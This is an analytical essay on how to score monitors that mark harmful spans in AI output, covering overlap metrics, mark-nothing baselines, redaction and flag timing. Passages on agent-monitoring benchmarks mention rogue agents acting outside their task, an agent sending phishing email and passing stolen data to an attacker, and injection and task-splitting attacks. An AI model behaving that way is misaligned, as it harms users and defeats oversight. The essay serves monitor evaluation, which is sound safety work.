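In Lee's example, a tagger gets the boundaries of two names exactly right and two partly right, misses one name, and tags one that isn't there. Its F1 is 0.6 if partly right boundaries earn half credit, but 0.2 under the strictest SemEval rule, which requires exact boundaries and the right label.

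Half a point for an overlapping span is just enough to ensure that marking a span that is sure to overlap a name never lowers F1. As with exact matching, marking one more span raises F1 whenever the credit for it exceeds half the current F1, and F1 is never above 1. Under this rule, which ignores labels, Manning's tagger would have an F1 of 96.3%, and deleting its near-misses would reduce that to 91.5%.

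Any-overlap matching is more generous. A predicted span counts as fully correct if it overlaps a reference span at all, and a reference span counts as found if any prediction overlaps it.

Other rules measure how much text the prediction and the reference share. Token F1 applies the usual F1 formula with each token as a separate case, and character F1 does the same with characters. Mu-SHROOM uses intersection over union (IoU). On a single response, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank predictions for that response the same way. They can rank monitors differently when averaged over several responses. A monitor with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two responses has a lower average IoU than one with 1 and 0.05 (0.50 against 0.525), but a higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.55).

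Token F1 also favours long spans if evaluators pool tokens across spans. Suppose a monitor finds a 200-token passage of instructions but misses three one-token slurs. Its token recall is 98.5%, although it missed three of the four harms. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a paper on detecting hallucinations from a language model's internal activations, avoids this by giving every span the same weight. Recall is the share of each reference span that the predictions cover, averaged over reference spans, which would be 25% in this example. Precision is the share of each predicted span that lies in the reference, averaged over predicted spans.

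Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as readings from servers or spacecraft, have a similar problem, because it is often unclear when an anomaly starts and ends. For years they usually handled this with point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. The evaluator counts every point of an anomaly as found if the detector flags any of them, then calculates F1 over all points. A stricter version, PA%K, makes this adjustment only if the detector flags at least K% of the anomaly.

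Finally, Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, the harmonic mean of two shares:

precision = share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span

recall = share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span

### One response under eight rules

Suppose a response has 400 tokens, of which tokens 101 to 140 are harmful. One monitor marks tokens 101 to 138, another marks only token 140, a third marks the whole response and a fourth marks nothing. Their F1 scores, or IoU where stated, are:

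| Rule | Tokens 101–138 | Token 140 alone | Whole response | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half credit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Point adjustment | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half credit gives the same score to a prediction that is almost perfect, one that flags a single token and one that flags the entire response. Any-overlap matching also scores all three the same, but higher. Of the rules in the table, only token F1, IoU and PA%K score the first monitor clearly above both bad ones.

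Span Coverage F1 gives full credit to a prediction that covers only part of the annotated passage, but none to one that extends past it. A monitor that marked tokens 101 to 141, one too many, would score 0, although its token F1 would be 0.99. Belikova and Rykov designed it this way because they think a detector shouldn't lose credit for marking less of a passage than the annotators did. When they cut predictions down to single characters, which covered 3.1% of the reference text on average, Span Coverage F1 was still perfect, while character F1 was 0.057. The measure is meant to accompany an overlap score, and this result is a good reason never to use it alone.

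Belikova and Rykov also tried a rule adapted from DetEval, a method for scoring programs that find text in images. A predicted span matches a reference span only if it covers at least 80% of the reference span and at least 40% of the prediction lies inside the reference span. Under this rule, the four monitors in the table score 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is probably what most people would want. But the scores depend heavily on how much text the annotators mark. When Belikova and Rykov scored each human annotator against the text that most of the others had marked, the average was 0.574. Against everything that any of the others had marked, it fell to 0.239, while average character F1 fell only from 0.653 to 0.568.

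### When one touch counts as a full catch

Point adjustment can make a poor detector look excellent. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives an example with one long anomaly and a detector that flags two short stretches, only one of them inside the anomaly. The detector's ordinary F1 is 0.17, but its point-adjusted F1 is 0.95.

A monitor can score well under point adjustment without looking at the data. Suppose each response in a set has 400 tokens, including a single harmful span of 40, and a monitor flags 5% of tokens at random. Its chance of touching a harmful span is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Over the whole set, its token F1 is 0.07 without point adjustment and 0.75 with it. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* that longer spans make this worse, because a lucky hit becomes more likely. The random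 monitor has a 40% chance of touching a ten-token span and an over 99% chance of touching a 100-token span, so it would seem much better at finding long instructions than short insults.

Point adjustment gives such high scores because it counts hits and false alarms in different units. One flagged token inside the harmful span counts as 40 true positives, whereas one flagged token elsewhere counts as a single false positive. Crediting the whole span is reasonable if a flag sends the response to a reviewer, who will read all of it whichever token was flagged. But then a false flag also makes the reviewer read a whole response. If the evaluator counts both hits and false alarms by response, the random monitor has perfect recall and a false positive rate of almost 100%, since nearly every 400-token response gets at least one flag.

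Because of this flaw, anomaly detection researchers could for some years hardly tell from their main score whether their detectors worked. According to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random anomaly scores could get a near-perfect F1 under point adjustment. Sørbø and Ruocco similarly describe a theoretical analysis in which random noise could outperform the best published methods on most of the common benchmarks, and a separate experiment that agreed with it.

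PA%K removes most of the credit that point adjustment gives a random monitor. With K at 20, the monitor would have to flag at least eight of the 40 harmful tokens to get any extra credit, which has a chance below one in a thousand. In a test on artificial data, Lyu found that random scores got an F1 of about 0.90 with point adjustment, 0.28 with K at 20 and 0.18 with K at 50.

There may be no scoring rule that behaves well in every respect. Wagner and colleagues listed nine properties that a measure for detecting anomalies in time series should have. For instance, detecting an anomaly should score higher than missing it, and a second alarm for the same anomaly should lower the score. None of the 37 existing measures they examined had all nine properties, so they designed one that does. However, their approach assumes that the labels are correct. This is reasonable for a machine with a known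 fault, but less so for harmful text, where the boundaries of a span can be a matter of opinion. A rule that penalises every token outside the official span would penalise some monitors only because they drew those boundaries differently.

### The best of several random attempts

Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill can also score well on the measures that replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 time series, each with one anomaly that typically took up 0.34% of the points. Some of the no-skill detectors gave random scores, some gave scores that drifted like a random walk, and others produced spikes at random places or regular intervals. Lyu called a measure gameable if, on at least a quarter of the series, such a detector reached at least 90% of the best score that any of six real detectors got on that series.

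| Measure | Typical score of one random attempt | Fooled by one attempt | Fooled by the best of 10 | Fooled by the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K = 50 | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.006 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
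| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

None of the replacement metrics was gameable when Lyu reported a single attempt. Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flagging points near an anomaly, became gameable when Lyu reported the best of three attempts, and the area under the ROC curve became gameable at the best of 11. Versions of the two area metrics that tolerate small shifts in time gave almost the same results as the ordinary versions.

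The two areas differ because luck can change the ROC area much more than the precision-recall area. A random score that drifts slowly may happen to be high throughout the only anomaly, which gives a large ROC area, or low throughout, which gives a small one. With enough attempts, one will look good. The precision-recall area of a random score stays close to the share of anomalous points, 0.34%, so even a lucky attempt rarely scores well. However, on one of the five other benchmarks, a precision-recall measure did become gameable after many attempts.

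Developers try many prompts, training runs and thresholds and then report the best result, so luck can raise the reported score above what the monitor's skill alone would earn. Lyu recommends reporting single runs, or at least stating how many attempts the reported one was chosen from. Choosing among versions on separate data also helps, as it does with thresholds.

### Marking everything

A monitor that marks every word has perfect recall under every scoring rule that measures shared text. If a share *s* of the text is harmful, its token F1 is 2s / (1 + s), the same formula as for a classifier that flags every response. This monitor therefore scores higher when more of the test text is harmful. In FineHarm, where about 20% of the words are labelled harmful, its token F1 would be about 0.33.

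Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, show how much this can distort a comparison. They combined six sets of model outputs in which people had marked the hallucinated words, and scored seven detectors, five of which mark spans, by token F1. One of the five, PsiloQA, seemed far better on some sets than on others. The third column here follows from the average word counts in the paper and pools all the words in a set:

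| Test set | Hallucinated words | F1 of marking every word | F1 of PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, summaries | 46% | 0.63 | 0.547 |
| Mu-SHROOM, answers | 34% | 0.51 | 0.556 |
| RAGTruth, answers | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.072 |
| RAGTruth, descriptions of data | 4.0% | 0.08 | 0.089 |

PsiloQA's F1 is never far from the score for marking every word. Huang and Lane conclude that it marks too much, which costs little where hallucinations are common and a great deal where they are rare. Someone who had seen only the first two rows might have thought it a decent detector. (Averaging F1 over responses instead of pooling the words would make the baseline somewhat lower, so the comparison is approximate.)

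Half credit and any-overlap matching don't protect against a monitor that marks the whole response. If a response has one harmful span, even a single word in a thousand, that monitor scores 0.5 under half credit and 1 under any-overlap matching.

### Responses with nothing to find

Token F1 and IoU are undefined when a response contains no harmful text and the monitor marks none, because both formulas give 0/0. Evaluators usually adopt the convention that the monitor scores 1 if the reference and the prediction are both empty, and 0 if only one of them is. The score of 1 is fair for a single response, since the monitor was right to mark nothing, but it causes problems when evaluators average scores over many responses.

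Suppose two monitors check the same 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful. The first finds all 50, with an average token F1 of 0.8 on those, but also marks something in 6% of the clean responses. The second never marks anything.

| | The monitor | Mark nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Points from 50 harmful responses | 40 | 0 |
| Points from 950 clean responses | 893 | 950 |
| Average score | 0.933 | 0.950 |

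The useless monitor wins, because the convention for empty responses brings true negatives back into the score. The average works out as

π × (average F1 on harmful responses) + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

which is the formula for accuracy with F1 in place of recall. Silence beats this monitor whenever its false positive rate is above 4.2%. With a base rate of 0.05%, the limit would be 0.04%.

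The convention also changes the best choice for a system that is unsure whether a response is harmful. If the response is clean with probability *c*, leaving it blank scores *c* on average. Marking a span scores (1 − *c*) times the score that the span would get if the response is harmful. For a system that typically scores 0.5 on harmful responses, leaving the response blank gives the higher average score whenever *c* is above one third. The system therefore does best by leaving some responses blank even when they are probably harmful. Su and colleagues used the same convention in the reward that made their hallucination detectors drift towards marking nothing.

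### Toxic spans

The best-known competition for marking harmful text used this convention. In SemEval-2021 Task 5, systems had to mark the toxic parts of online comments, and the organisers averaged character F1 over the comments. Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, tried a range of methods, from very simple to fairly elaborate:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Label words as toxic at random | 0.17 |
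| Mark every word on a list of 1,616 hate words | 0.332 |
| Mark every word with negative sentiment | 0.378 |
| Mark words that meet either condition | 0.418 |
| Mark the words that a hate-speech classifier attends to most | 0.609 |
| Combine three taggers of the kind used in NER | 0.684 |

Word lists get more than half of the best score, so much of the task is recognising rude words. The method based on a classifier's attention fully detected 78% of one-word toxic spans but only 16% of longer ones. This weakness isn't visible in its F1 of 0.609, but it would matter a great deal for threats or instructions.

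The average also includes comments with no marked span, even though the organisers had chosen only toxic comments. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) report in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* that these make up 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments. They suggest that the annotators may have disagreed about which words were toxic, or agreed that the comment was toxic as a whole without any particular words being responsible. A system that marks nothing therefore scores 0.197 on the test set, a little more than Salemi and colleagues got by labelling words at random. That score comes entirely from toxic comments, and a system that marks the offending sentence in one of them gets 0 for that comment. Veiled threats and insinuations are presumably common among these comments, so the rule rewards systems for marking nothing in some of the most subtly harmful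 ones.

Some labels are wrong. Salemi and colleagues found a comment that calls people liars and thugs, but its official toxic span is "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing". A system that marks "liars" there gets no partial credit, because the two spans don't overlap.

Schouten and colleagues also tested how well systems work on comments from a different source than their training data. BERT, trained on the competition's comments, had an F1 of 64.4 out of 100 on the toxic comments in the test set. When trained on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, it had an F1 of 25.7 on the same comments. A ready-made list of abusive words got 46.1. A word list's score is therefore worth reporting beside that of any system that marks toxic text, because the word list may well be the better choice for material from a new source.

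### Silence in SHROOM-Visions 2026

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams marked hallucinations in AI-written text about images. Teams could enter systems in English, French, Italian and Chinese. One of the main measures was IoU, and a character counted as hallucinated if any annotator had marked it.

Under the paper's rule, items with "empty predictions or references" score 1.0. Read literally, this would give a perfect score to a system that never marks anything, because its predictions are always empty. The organisers ran such a system as a baseline, and it scored 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese. Annotators had marked nothing in 15.5% of the English responses and 25.5% of the Chinese ones, so the scoring program must give the point only when both the prediction and the reference are empty. Another team following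 the paper's wording could easily write a scoring program that gives very different results. Running the mark-nothing baseline is the simplest way to check which rule a program applies.

The baseline looks weak overall, but its score varies a great deal with how the organisers chose the responses. Some responses were a random sample of what the models wrote. For others, people wrote text with deliberate errors, so nearly all of those responses contained an error to find.

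| Chinese responses | Mark nothing | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, with deliberate errors | 0.048 | 0.575 |
| Random sample of models' output | 0.480 | 0.579 |

The best systems score about equally well on both sets. On the random sample, though, the best is only 0.10 ahead of the baseline of marking nothing, and two submitted systems scored below that baseline, at 0.460 and 0.458. The random sample is also the set most like ordinary use. On real traffic with far fewer errors, the baseline would score close to 1, so even a good system could barely beat it.

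L1cache, a text-only system, shows the effect on rankings. It never saw the images that the responses described, and its "clean gating" step presumably returns nothing when a response looks clean. The organisers also measured the correlation between each system's confidence and the annotators' marks, with a similar rule for empty cases. By this measure, L1cache came fifth in English on the random sample, where 30% of the responses had no marked hallucination, but 21st on the human-written responses, where only about 1% had none. Credit for correctly marking nothing probably explains much of its higher rank on the random sample.

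Vázquez and colleagues noticed the problem themselves. Across all languages, systems marked no hallucinations in 35% of responses, compared with 18.5% for annotators. The systems may simply have missed hallucinations, but an incentive to mark nothing would produce the same gap. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that future competitions add a separate measure for responses with nothing marked. One participant, Harish, submitted a paper on the subject instead of a system. According to its title, half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing.

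### Keeping the clean responses apart

Schouten and colleagues had to solve this problem because they added non-toxic comments to their tests. They kept the convention but averaged the scores for toxic and non-toxic texts separately, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. The table shows some of their results on HateXplain, where 40.6% of the test posts are non-toxic. The row for marking nothing and the column for a plain average over all posts follow from their figures:

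| Method | Toxic posts | Non-toxic posts | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | 3 | 100 | 43 | 6 |
| Mark the words that most influenced a toxicity classifier | 54.0 | 7.0 | 35 | 12.4 |
| BERT, trained to mark spans | 74.9 | 12.3 | 49 | 21.1 |
| The same, but only where a classifier finds the post toxic | 59.5 | 81.5 | 68 | 68.7 |

The plain average ranks marking nothing above the second method, even though the second method finds many toxic words. The harmonic mean ranks marking nothing last, because a very low score on either kind of post pulls the result down. It would give 0 to a monitor that marked every word, because that monitor would fail on every non-toxic post. An ordinary average of the two figures would be much less effective, since it would give 52 for marking nothing.

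The separate columns for toxic and non-toxic posts are more useful than either summary. BERT looks like the best system on toxic posts, but it also marks something in 88% of the non-toxic ones. Schouten and colleagues had tuned it for toxic posts alone, which is fine if another program has already removed the non-toxic ones. When a classifier filters the posts first, BERT's score on toxic posts drops 15 points, but it becomes usable on a mix of toxic and non-toxic posts.

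The harmonic mean still has two weaknesses. On the SemEval comments, a system that marked nothing would score 33, more than some of the word lists, because some toxic comments have no marked span. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving those comments out of the span score and checking only whether the system flags them as toxic. The harmonic mean also ignores the base rate, as balanced accuracy does, so it can't show precision in real use.

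Another remedy is to pool the text before calculating the score. In *Evaluation metric clarification*, the contestant bloodaxe asked how a tile without water would be scored in a competition to map floodwater on radar images. The organisers replied that they add up the intersections over all images and divide by the sum of the unions, so no single tile needs a score. A tile without water contributes nothing if the program leaves it blank, and lowers the score if the program marks water there.

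Pooling ranks the monitors correctly on the 1,000 responses. Suppose each harmful span has 40 tokens, and the monitor finds 32 of them, marks eight harmless tokens beside them, and marks 40 tokens in each clean response that it flags. Its pooled token F1 is 0.51, while a monitor that marks nothing scores 0. If the base rate were 0.05% instead of 5%, the pooled F1 would be 0.013, which correctly reflects that almost everything the monitor marks is harmless. But long passages count for more than short ones, so a monitor could miss every slur with little effect on its score. The average-coverage rule from *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* avoids this if evaluators average over all the spans in the test set rather than response by response.

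The most transparent option is to report both the false positive rate on clean responses and the average token F1 on harmful ones. Harmful responses that the monitor leaves blank must count as 0 in the F1 average, or the monitor can again gain by skipping difficult responses. The monitor in the example would then have a false positive rate of 6% and an F1 of 0.8, while the one that marks nothing would have a false positive rate of 0% and an F1 of 0.

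## When is a partial catch no catch at all?

Partial credit rewards a monitor for catching half of a harmful span, but the value of that half depends on what happens after the flag. Suppose 100 responses each contain one harmful span. One monitor marks half of every span, while another marks 50 spans completely and misses the other 50. Neither marks any harmless text.

| | Half of every span | All of 50 spans |
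|---|---|---|
| Average share of a span marked | 50% | 50% |
| Average IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average token F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Recall, any overlap | 100% | 50% |
| Recall, exact match | 0% | 50% |
| Correct alerts for a reviewer | 100 | 50 |
| Spans that redaction removes completely | 0 | 50 |

If each flag prompts a reviewer to read the whole response, the first monitor is twice as good. If a program deletes the marked text to protect secrets such as passwords, the second is better, because the first leaves half of every secret visible.

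**No single overlap score can rank these monitors correctly for both uses.** Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a fully marked span and *h* points for a half-marked one. The first monitor gets 100*h* points and the second gets 50, so the first scores higher if *h* is above one half and lower if it is below. Average token F1 sets *h* at two thirds, and exact matching sets it at zero. IoU sets it at one half, so the monitors tie.

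### Redacting personal data

Much of the research on redaction concerns personal data. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of anonymising text on 151 synthetic online texts and 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It reports token recall, the share of personal tokens that a method masks, and entity recall, which counts a name or date as protected only if the method masks every mention of it.

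Some results for the online texts are below. Direct identifiers, such as names, can identify a person on their own. Quasi-identifiers, such as a date of birth, can do so when combined.

| Method | Token recall | Direct identifiers fully masked | Quasi-identifiers fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a tagger | 88.3% | 87.3% | 71.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to redact | 92.1% | 99.4% | 71.2% |
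| GPT-4.1, told to redact | 98.4% | 100% | 92.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 masked 92% of the personal tokens but left at least one mention of 29% of the quasi-identifiers. Part of the gap arises because token recall also counts direct identifiers, which are easier to find, but incomplete masking contributes too. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of clinical notes, notes that a model can tag most of a span's tokens and still miss its boundary. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a comparison of anonymisation tools, found that a tool may remove some mentions of a name and leave others, and one remaining mention is enough to reveal it.

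The standard is even harder to meet for a whole document, since a single miss can expose someone. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested tools that replace personal data before a document goes to an outside language model. The test included 1,000 synthetic documents in UK English, with an average of about 26 names, addresses, organisations and identifying numbers in each. Three of the tools did as follows:

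| Tool | Numbers fully hidden | Names, addresses and organisations fully hidden | Documents with a whole item visible | Documents with an item not fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% | 83.5% |
| Presidio | 92.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 100% |
| OpenAI privacy-filter | 95.7% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 96.8% |

GLiNER Guard fully hid about 92% of all the items, but 83.5% of documents still contained at least one item that it hadn't fully hidden. This is roughly what we should expect with 26 chances to fail per document. If its errors were independent, the figure would be 88%. One of its typical mistakes was to mask a person's full name in the text but miss the name in the signature.

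Presidio and OpenAI's privacy-filter rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. Presidio left whole items visible in fewer documents, but it missed all or part of something in every document. Under the looser count, which includes only items left wholly visible, an address is safe if the tool masks any part of it, even if the street or town still shows. OpenAI's tool doesn't look for organisations, so it often leaves their full names in place. If organisations weren't counted, it would have left a whole item visible in 33% of documents instead of 81%.

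The looser count is defensible for addresses, because a town alone is far less likely to identify someone than a full address. But the value of a partial mask depends on what is still visible, which the share of characters covered doesn't measure. Hiding the first half of "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" is much more useful than hiding the second half.

Beskorovainyi also built a tool on top of GLiNER Guard, and it left a whole item visible in only 0.2% of the documents. This figure is probably too optimistic for real use, because Beskorovainyi developed the tool using documents from the same generator as the test documents. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* also reported good results, but on real emergency department notes. Its best model had an F1 of 96.7% and a recall of 93.3% when scored by whole note. The model left a name in only four of 3,000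 notes, and one of those four contained a patient's name.

### When the remaining text gives the secret away

Even full masking may not be enough, because a reader can sometimes work out what is missing. Oh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the anonymised texts and infer facts about each person, such as age, occupation and nationality. In the court judgments, Longformer had fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers, but it protected only 33% of the personal information when a roughly correct guess counted as half a leak. This is partly because a text can reveal some of these facts, such as a person's sex, without stating them.

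One method did better on the short online texts by repeatedly asking a language model what it could still infer and then removing the clues. With GPT-4.1, it protected 87% of the information in those texts, but only 36% in the much longer judgments. The method was designed to protect one person per text, and the judgments mention four on average.

Token recall can be a misleading measure of how well a program redacts dangerous instructions. The program could delete nine steps out of ten and leave the only one that a reader couldn't have found elsewhere. It could also make the instructions useless by deleting a single quantity, although its token recall would be tiny. A proper evaluation has to test what a reader can still do with the remaining text.

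### Flags that come too late or too early

Most detection scores also ignore when a flag comes. A monitor that flags only the last sentence of a set of dangerous instructions has the same recall as one that flags only the first. But if a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, flagging the last sentence is too late to keep the earlier ones from the user.

Felicia and colleagues designed StepShield to measure this for AI agents. Each rogue run in the benchmark has a label for the first step at which the agent does something outside its task. The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the monitor's first flag comes at that step or within the next three. Earlier flags get no credit. Multiplying this rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that the monitor flags in time:

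| Monitor | Recall | Early intervention rate | Rogue runs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.97 | 85% |
| Pattern guard and judge combined | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% |
| Pattern guard | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Flag every run at a random step | 100% | 0.24 | 24% |

The two judges differ by seven points in recall but flag the same share of rogue runs in time. The pattern guard has nearly the same recall as the o4-mini judge, but it does slightly worse than flagging every run at random.

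The pattern guard's first flag comes on average five steps before the agent does anything wrong, because its patterns match harmless code. Whether such an early flag counts as a catch again depends on how it is used. If the flag stops the run, it prevents the harm, but only by luck, and the same guard would also stop 78% of clean runs. If the flag goes to a reviewer, the reviewer will find a harmless step and may well let the agent continue.

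The three-step window is also debatable. Felicia and colleagues chose it to match the typical time a person or an automatic switch needs to halt an agent. In their setup, the monitor reads each action before the agent carries it out, so a flag at the rogue step itself can prevent the harm. If that step deletes a database, a flag one step later comes too late to prevent the deletion but gets the same credit. On a larger set of 639 rogue runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge had an early intervention rate of 0.59 with the three-step window and 0.34 with a one-step window.

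Other researchers tie the window to the harm instead of a fixed number of steps. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) mark three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. They train a monitor to let the agent continue before the first point, preferably ask for clarification between the first and second, and stop it at any step from the second point to the third.

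*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the harmful goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early to earn credit, and one at message 71 too late.

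Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks in which a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. But when scored by this rule, all 17 monitor configurations were poor at placing their first flag inside the window on these attacks. The windows were typically ten messages long, compared with two for attacks in which a tool's output contained malicious instructions. Random flags would hit the longer windows more often, so the two kinds of attack need separate random baselines.

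### Stopping a response midway

Li and colleagues measured how much of a harmful chatbot response their Streaming Content Monitor reads before stopping it. They calculated F1 separately for harmful and harmless responses and averaged the two. The monitor's three versions scored between 95.6 and 97.9 out of 100, after reading 18% of a response on average. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

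This is much better than waiting for the end, but users would still see some harmful text. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words. A third of those words are labelled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly through the response. In a typical response, the first 18% would be about 75 words, around 25 of them harmful. Whether that matters depends on the type of harm, because 75 words is enough for an insult but probably too few for detailed instructions.

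Stopping a response early also doesn't prove that the monitor detected the harm. Fang and colleagues had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses where the harm was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the largest version of the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop before the first unsafe token. They may have reacted to alarming words, or they may have correctly predicted where the response was going. Fang and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they were comparing these monitors with their own.

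A monitor that reacts to the word "overdose" will also stop harmless advice on how to prevent one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to avoid this. When the monitor flags a token, a second model predicts how the response will continue and judges the whole response. The system blocks the response only if the second model also classifies it as unsafe.

They tested this on four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on disguised harmful requests:

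| | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second check | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| With the second check | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second check prevented three-quarters of the wrongful refusals and let through very few extra attacks. However, the chatbot keeps generating text while the second model runs, so a correct flag may take effect later, and the share of successful attacks doesn't measure that delay.

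A more informative evaluation fixes the false positive rate and reports both recall and delay. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) does this for 813 unsafe responses. At a 5% limit on the false positive rate, its monitor detected 83.6% of them with a median delay of five tokens, and Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 84.7% with a delay of seven. At a 1% limit, the delays rose to about eight and 17 tokens, respectively. Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two unsafe tokens in a row, which may explain part of the difference in delay.

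An early trial in the same paper shows that recall is a poor guide to how quickly a monitor detects harm. The researchers trained a version of their monitor without a larger model's labels for where the harm begins. It detected 85.0% of the harmful responses, slightly more than the final version, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of five. Anyone choosing by recall alone would have picked the slower version. The result comes from a single training run.

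Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses but counted a flag as on time if it came at any point up to the end of the sentence where the harm begins. Under this rule, a monitor that flagged the first word of every response would always be on time. Readers therefore need to see the timing score alongside a false positive rate on harmless responses, which Kavumba and colleagues tested separately.

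Delay matters less if the service holds back each sentence until the monitor has checked it, as Yu and colleagues' system does. The flag then comes before the user sees the sentence, even if the monitor needs every word to flag it. The flag can still come too late if the harm began several sentences earlier.

### When any flag counts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a looser rule in its tests on recorded attacks. Anthropic grades the whole response for harmful detail, but counts the attack as stopped if the classifier flags the response at any point while the model is writing it. An attack can therefore count as stopped even if the response gave nearly all of the instructions before the flag. Anthropic notes that this rule may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

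When few attacks get through, a small number of late flags can make the true rate much higher than the measured one. Under this rule, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. If just 1% of the flagged attacks had already produced enough harmful detail, the true figure would be about 2.4%. The real number of late flags could be much lower or higher. Anthropic could find out by cutting each response off at the flag and grading only the text before it.

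The looser rule is less of a problem for comparing classifiers that flag at about the same point. Otherwise, a classifier that flags later, with more evidence, would score higher than one that flags sooner but misses slightly more attacks. The earlier-flagging classifier might protect people better on a service that shows text immediately.

### What a late flag is still good for

The argument for ignoring timing is that monitors have uses besides blocking. A flag raised after a conversation ends can still lead a company to review the account, suspend a user who keeps asking for dangerous instructions, or warn someone whose data an agent has leaked. The leaked data can't be recalled, but its owner can change any exposed passwords. For these uses, a monitor that detects 95% of harmful conversations after they end is better than one that detects 85% as they happen.

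Timing matters even less for estimating how common harm is. A monitor that waits for the whole response can use all the evidence. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on complete responses raised far fewer false alarms when they read to the end. So a company might reasonably use one monitor to stop harmful responses and a slower one to count them.

Stopping responses early can make harmful ones harder to count. If a monitor ends a response after 18% of the text, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the rest would have been harmful. The company could check by letting the model finish a sample of the stopped responses without showing the rest to the user.
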